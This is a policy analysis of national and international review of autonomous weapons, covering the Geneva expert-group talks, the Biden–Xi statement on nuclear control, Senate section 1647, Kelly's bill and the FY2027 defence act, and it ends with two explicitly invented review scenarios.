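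The parties agreed on a compromise before dawn on 21 November, under a consensus rule that allowed any one of the 128 to block the outcome. The expert group will "elaborate" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether it will be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. The mandate goes further than the previous one, which was to formulate elements of an instrument. But the states that opposed binding rules have conceded nothing, and any of them can refuse them again in 2028.

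Some observers and former officers would rather negotiate outside the convention, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa, which favours a treaty, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere. Supporters could finish a treaty faster without its opponents, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier bans. A treaty without them might make autonomous weapons less respectable, but it would do little to reassure commanders in any of the three countries about the other two.

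### What the draft asks of national reviews

The public draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers national reviews in its fourth part. Before any deployment, and throughout a weapon's life, states "should":

- determine by legal review whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances;
- review changes that significantly affect how the weapon selects and engages targets, or what effects it has;
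- test the weapon, including in realistic simulations of its use, and train its operators and commanders;
- reduce unintended bias and automation bias as far as possible.

The first item closely follows Article 36, so it would add little for states already bound by that rule. It would matter more for the United States and Israel, which are not bound by it, although the word "should" leaves them free to ignore the item. The draft uses "must" and "shall" only for other duties, such as holding individuals accountable.

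The second item deals with the hardest problem for reviewers of autonomous weapons, but it seems to have dropped out before September. France listed legal reviews of modified systems and the technical details of testing among the subjects missing from the adopted text. The United States said the experts had run out of time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. The group can return to both subjects in 2027.

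The draft also encourages states to exchange review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. The Lieber Institute attributes similarly cautious wording in an earlier Geneva text to the same two concerns. Even limited exchanges could help a little, because a government that knows how its rival tests software updates has some evidence of how seriously the rival takes accidents. It still can't check whether the rival follows its own procedure.

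The draft's only reference to ethics is "due regard for ethical considerations" within the chain of command, and its section on reviews does not cover crises or arms races. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. A treaty ban would settle one of the main ethical questions, so national reviewers would no longer have to decide it case by case.

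### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

China and the United States had already accepted a narrower restraint. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The game suggests that this was possible without inspections because c is far above 1. Letting software launch nuclear weapons would save a few minutes at most and risk the destruction of the country that did it, so each leader has good reason to keep people in control, whatever the other does.

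The statement is political and created no legal duty. The two governments had not turned it into a formal agreement when Biden left office two months later, and it does not bind President Trump. The defence act for fiscal 2025 gives the American commitment some separate support by making it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Nobody outside China can check how its nuclear command system works, and Russia was not part of the statement.

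It also covers only the decision to use the weapons. A president could keep that decision and still rely on software to judge whether an attack was under way. If the software misidentified a conventional glider as nuclear, the president would be in much the same position as the Patriot crews of 2003, in control of the launch but with little time to discover that the warning was wrong.

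## Proposals to make review binding

A law is harder to undo than a joint statement by two presidents, which lasts only as long as their successors want it to. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put rules for autonomous weapons into the annual defence bill. One would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, unless another law allowed it. Others would write a version of the Pentagon's senior review into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting a directive.

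### What the Senate committee approved

Section 1647 of U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) covers lethal autonomous weapons and AI that helps people confirm, track or decide to attack a target. Directive 3000.09 probably leaves out the second category. According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The text also borrows heavily from a bill by Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat.

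The Pentagon would have to build these features into each system:

- operators can supervise it during a mission;
- they can intervene, or stop its use of force, at any stage;
- they can take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it;
- it shows them its status and the logic of its decisions;
- it records target data, decision logic and operators' actions, so that investigators can review an attack afterwards.

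These duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the first three only "when appropriate given system design". The second phrase is a serious weakness because, if engineers design a drone to attack without a radio link, its sponsor can argue that supervision is not appropriate to the design. The record-keeping rule also has a practical problem, since a drone that explodes on its target destroys any record it has not already transmitted.

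The testing rules are stronger. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that each system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, whichever purchasing route the system took. The office's staff feared that the services could avoid tests by using the faster "middle tier" route, and this requirement would close that gap. However, the section doesn't set an acceptable failure rate.

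It also creates a central repository of incidents. Units would have to report malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and near misses, including cases where a system picked the wrong target and a person stopped it in time. Such cases can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. The committee wants the repository modelled on aviation safety reporting. American pilots have reported their mistakes to NASA since 1976, partly because NASA has no power to punish them. The Pentagon would run its repository itself, so operators may be less candid, although the section requires a way for them to raise concerns without fear of reprisal.

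Like the Biden–Xi statement, the nuclear rule covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that warns of an attack. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left it out.

### A senior review with fewer seniors

The Arms Control Association says section 1647 would codify the existing senior review, but the section would also change who conducts it. Under Directive 3000.09, three top officials must agree. Under section 1647, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering could verify a weapon alone after consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Alternatively, the defence secretary could designate someone else, and the section does not rule out the manager who buys the drones.

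The Under Secretary for Policy, the official most likely to ask how a rival or an ally will react, would lose the right to approve or reject a weapon. The Pentagon could keep all three approvals as its own policy, but the law would not require them.

In other respects the committee's version is stricter. Review would begin before prototyping, earlier than it does now. Each verification would expire after three years, and weapons that had passed review or been exempt under the directive would need verification unless the section itself exempted them. But if engineers update a drone's software every month, it could go through 36 versions before its verification expires. A "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon would also count as verified, and the section doesn't define how similar it has to be. The section also doesn't require the Pentagon to withdraw a weapon whose verification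 has lapsed.

Section 1647's exemptions are also looser in places than the directive's. The directive exempts supervised defences against sudden attacks only if they protect crewed ships, vehicles, aircraft or bases, and it still requires them to undergo testing and legal review. Section 1647 has no such condition on what they protect, and its own testing and legal rules don't apply to exempt weapons. Testing and legal review of those weapons would then depend on other policies, which the Pentagon can change.

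The definition of an autonomous weapon has a similar problem, because it excludes a weapon whose only autonomy is terminal guidance towards a "target class" that an operator designated by the time of launch. The directive, by contrast, doesn't count a type of target as a selected target. Under the exclusion, the maker of a drone that hunts one model of radar could argue that the law doesn't cover the drone. A reviewer could reply that searching an area for an hour is more than terminal guidance. The section's list of exceptions supports the reviewer, since it exempts terminal guidance only for targets an operator designated individually. Congress would do better to settle in the text whether such drones are covered than to leave that to a drone's sponsor.

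### Kelly's veto

The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Kelly introduced on 4 June, has most of the same design features and an almost identical repository. The main difference is that it would bar the Pentagon from fielding certain autonomous weapons until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had certified them. At present the director can report that a weapon performs badly but cannot stop the Pentagon from fielding it.

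Before the director could certify a weapon, an independent "red team" would have to try to defeat it with jamming, deception and broken communications. The office would also have to publish its testing standards within 18 months, so outsiders could at least see what a weapon had to pass.

| | Directive 3000.09 now | Senate committee's section 1647 | Kelly's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Formal development, then fielding, of non-exempt autonomous weapons | Prototyping or formal development, then fielding; includes AI used in lethal targeting | Fielding a weapon that can attack without human supervision |
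| Who decides | Three senior officials, who must agree | One under secretary or the secretary's designee, after consultation | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
| Evidence | Design, realistic tests, legal review | Much the same, with detailed testing rules | Reliability tests, red-team attack, proof that people can exercise responsibility |
| Who can waive it | Deputy secretary, for urgent military need | No waiver clause, but a broad exception for crises and war | Nobody |
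| When to repeat it | After a substantial change | Every three years, with tests of new operating states | Retest after a significant software update or change of surroundings |
| What follows a refusal | No fielding without a waiver | Requirement unmet, but no stated penalty | A legal bar on fielding |

Kelly's bill gives the strongest power to block a weapon but covers the narrowest range of weapons. It would not require a certificate for a drone that attacks trucks while an operator watches, although the directive requires senior review for it. The bill also requires no review before development, so the director could not refuse a weapon until the Pentagon had already spent most of the money.

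After last year's staff cuts, the test office may not be able to use a veto well. It would either certify weapons slowly or approve them without close review. A senator who wants Kelly's version would also have to win the argument over the office's budget.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly had added a provision to the defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. Section 1647 adopts Kelly's phrase "ultimate human responsibility" and the design features, but not the director's veto. Two other Democratic senators, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin, introduced separate bills. The Arms Control Association found the committee's text less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

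### Software that recommends targets

The House committee chose a lighter approach. Its version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The new policy would have to include procedures for identifying which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. The requirement would apply to "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous ones, a term broad enough to include software that only recommends targets.

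Naming a responsible officer partly addresses the worry that nobody will be to blame for a machine's mistake, but an officer can be responsible for 1,000 approvals a day without having time to check any of them. The Senate committee's rules come closer to addressing that problem by requiring tests, training and enough information for operators to understand what the software is doing. Neither version sets a minimum time for checking a target or requires the Pentagon to measure how long its analysts take.

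Existing law covers some of this software. Last year's defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. A targeting program with 40 users would not qualify, even if it informed many strikes.

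### Gaps for civilians, and an invitation to use more

Section 1647 sorts systems into two levels of risk, and the testing rules apply in full only to Level 2. A weapon is Level 2 if its failure would pose a moderate or high risk to human life. An AI software program is instead Level 2 if it uses data protected by American privacy or health-records law, or if its failure would severely affect the Pentagon's ability to carry out the program's mission.

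The definition for software leaves out the risk of harm to civilians, although the section mentions it among the risks its levels are meant to reduce. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets and five of them are schools or clinics. If the other 995 strikes go well, an official could decide that the errors did not severely affect the mission and rate the program Level 1, so it would need only the tests relevant to its authorised functions. Negotiators could close this gap by adding harm to civilians to the definition.

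A larger gap comes at the end of the section. Its rules must not be read as preventing rapid deployment in "a national security crisis", a military conflict or a war, and it doesn't define a crisis. In the first two months or so of 2026 the United States raided Venezuela and went to war with Iran, so officials could often use this exception.

The exception could even reduce how much Congress is told, because officials who relied on it could argue that they had waived nothing and owed the defence committees no notice. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text doesn't mention waivers, so it is unclear whether the present power to grant them would survive. They also recommend that the Pentagon tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than expected.

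Kelly's bill would do more for civilians in one respect, by creating a Pentagon office to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm. The office could give reviewers evidence of the effects of earlier weapons, though it would not approve weapons itself.

Critics also object to the committee's overall purpose. Section 1647 makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. The Arms Control Association reads this as largely endorsing the military's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee listed permission for a new robotics and autonomous systems command among the bill's achievements, as a way to encourage the Pentagon to "adopt the future of warfare".

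The criticism is accurate, but wide use and careful review are compatible. Civil aviation, for example, grew enormously under strict safety rules. The policy would matter most in borderline cases, where an official with doubts about a drone would have to explain why using it was not "practicable". That official could refuse more easily under a neutral policy.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked both committees to ensure that service members have final authority over the use of lethal autonomous weapons. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also called for safeguards in this year's bill. The committee kept the Pentagon's looser standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

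The committee describes its own rules as temporary, until the technology matures enough to need less direct oversight. It sets no date and doesn't name anyone to decide when that has happened. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could let detailed rules expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them. That would keep the rules current, but a drone's maker might wait for them to lapse.

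### From the June text to the December bill

The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June. It had debated the full bill in closed session, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House passed its bill on 22 July, after a procedural vote needed to bring it to the floor had failed. The Senate bill got no further than a motion to begin considering it, on 27 July, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026).

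Leaders of the two committees then negotiated a common text from the Senate committee's bill and the one the House had passed. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released it on 8 December, when both chambers still had to vote on it and the president had to sign it. Basumallik and colleagues had warned in July that any final provision on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from the committees' drafts. The December announcement doesn't mention section 1647, so the final law may not keep the June wording.

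The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), keeps several testing provisions. Section 217 includes a proposal from a House Armed Services Committee draft for regional test centres and a national register of test facilities. Section 218 includes a Senate provision on an alternative testing route for some programmes. Section 212 covers the operational test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, which the office had taken off its website over the summer.

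Other sections concern the use of autonomy itself. Section 226 covers autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, and section 113 covers standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones.

The most useful model for binding review is section 238, which prohibits trainee pilots from flying the T-7 training jet until testing and corrective actions are complete. Congress is evidently willing to forbid the use of a particular aircraft until it has been tested and fixed, at least when American pilots are at risk.

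### Putting the strategic question into law

Section 1647, Kelly's bill and the House committee's provision would not cover a hypersonic missile aimed at fixed coordinates, because a person has chosen its target. None of them requires reviewers to assess whether a weapon would make nuclear war more likely. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA*, a one-page summary, lists hypersonics among the technologies its bill "accelerates".

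Section 1519 of the Senate committee's bill would require a strategic assessment if the president proposed to reduce the nuclear stockpile. The commander of American nuclear forces would have to compare those forces with other countries' and judge whether they could still carry out their missions. The defence secretary would have to send Congress the assessment "unchanged", with any comments attached separately. No similar duty would apply if the Pentagon proposed to add several hundred hypersonic missiles.

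Congress could revive the arms control impact statements of 1975 to 1994 with that rule added. The old statements failed partly because the departments that wanted the weapons edited the text, and because some statements arrived too late. A new law could name an author outside the service that wants the missile, forbid anyone to edit the text, and require the statement before the first production contract. Whether a missile needs a statement should depend on its range and likely targets, since cost is a poor guide to danger. The law could also require a new statement whenever the planned number of missiles doubled. But a statement only informs Congress, and a majority that wanted the missile could ignore it.

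Withholding money is stronger, because work on the weapon stops unless somebody acts, but the effect depends on the amount. Section 1514 of the Senate committee's bill would withhold 15% of the travel budget of the Air Force secretary's office until the Air Force delivers a strategy for its ageing nuclear missiles. That would embarrass the people concerned but leave the missiles in service. Withholding production money would be more serious. If the Army's next contract were also for 67 Dark Eagles, Congress could release enough money for 16, or two batteries, and withhold the other three quarters until it received a strategic assessment.

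A condition like that also needs a rule for what happens if the assessment never comes. If the money stays frozen, a slow or hostile reviewer can block the missile without giving a reason. If the money is released automatically after six months, the Army has an incentive to delay the reviewer by withholding information. Congress could start the six-month period only once the reviewer confirms that it has the necessary documents. Congress should also choose carefully who certifies the result. For the neutron warhead, the Senate left certification to President Carter, who was asking for the money.

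A third possibility is to give Congress its own technical experts. It had some from 1972 to 1995 in the Office of Technology Assessment, whose board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In 1988 the office warned that the software for President Reagan's planned missile defence might fail catastrophically when first used in war. Congress closed the office to save roughly $22 million a year, which after inflation is slightly more than the estimated price of one Dark Eagle hypersonic missile.

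A new congressional office could question the Pentagon's assumptions without depending on it for money. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government on defence, did depend on Pentagon money, and it needed another sponsor to continue when the Pentagon ended its contract in 2019. The new office would still need staff, security clearances and a legal right to see target lists and test data. Last year Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of advanced AI, but gave the committee no budget or staff of its own. By 30 June, three months after the deadline, no public document indicated whether the committee existed.

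These three remedies work best together. An independent office could write the statement, and production money could be withheld until Congress received it. Congress could still buy the missile after an unfavourable assessment. That is reasonable, because elected members should make the final choice, but they would have to make it knowing what the experts thought.

### Two hypothetical weapons

Suppose a country's navy wants to field an automatic interceptor and its army wants a conventional hypersonic missile. The figures below are also invented. Neither would need verification under section 1647 or a certificate under Kelly's bill, because the interceptor is a supervised defence against sudden attacks and a person chooses the missile's targets.

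When a ship's captain turns on automatic mode, the interceptor fires at anything its radar classifies as an incoming missile within 30 kilometres. The crew can cancel a shot.

| Review | Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Can the crew confine it to lawful targets? | Technical file, planned use at sea, how it classifies airliners | Field with limits: no automatic mode in port or near airports |
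| Testing | How often does it fire at the wrong aircraft? | 3,000 passes by friendly and civilian aircraft without a false alarm | Field with limits: automatic mode only during an attack |
| Ethical | Who answers for a mistake, and who is at risk? | Log of who turned on automatic mode; targets are missiles | Field |
| Strategic | Could it start a fight? | Records of encounters with a rival's patrol aircraft | Field with limits: automatic mode off in routine encounters |

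The testers limited automatic mode to times when the ship is under attack because, even after 3,000 clean passes, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Suppose 200 aircraft a day pass within range in a busy strait. If the captain left automatic mode on for a 30-day patrol, it would assess 6,000 aircraft and might fire at six of them. If the captain used it only during a 20-minute attack, about three aircraft would be in range, and the chance of firing at one would be at most about 3 in 1,000. Dozens of sailors could die if it were left off during a real attack, so the navy should field it with the testers' limit.

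The hypersonic missile is a truck-launched glider with a range of 2,500 kilometres. The army wants to use it against 40 bunkers and radar sites in a nuclear-armed country.

| Review | Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Does any rule forbid it, and can crews aim it accurately? | Accuracy data, warhead effects, types of target | Field with limits: avoid crowded cities unless the military gain is large |
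| Testing | Does it arrive, and does it destroy a bunker? | Five successful flights, none against a realistic bunker | Hold until it has hit realistic targets |
| Ethical | May the state impose this risk on people in other countries? | Expected civilian deaths, including those from a mistaken nuclear response | Hold until the strategic review has estimated that risk |
| Strategic | Would an attack look like an attempt to disarm the enemy? | Target list, intelligence on command posts, war games | Hold until planners deal with ten sites that also serve nuclear forces |

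Five successful flights can't rule out a failure rate of 45%. Planners who want a 90% chance of destroying each bunker need one missile per bunker if the missile works 95% of the time, but three if it works only 55% of the time. A battery of eight missiles could then attack two bunkers instead of eight. These calculations assume that a missile that arrives always destroys the bunker, which nobody has tested.

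The strategic hold would be the hardest to resolve. Generals would object that the ten shared sites include a headquarters directing attacks on their ships. Planners could remove all ten from the list, or keep them but allow only the president to approve a strike. Keeping them preserves more of the missile's military value, but the enemy can't see the restriction and may still fear for its nuclear forces. If the war games suggested that enemy commanders would respond with nuclear weapons before they knew what had been hit, the reviewers should insist on removing the sites.

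The army could reasonably field two batteries after successful tests against realistic bunkers and a change to the target list. An order for 300 more missiles would require another strategic review, though the lawyers would have nothing new to examine. The interceptor would need new legal, testing and ethical reviews if the navy wanted to use it against small crewed boats.
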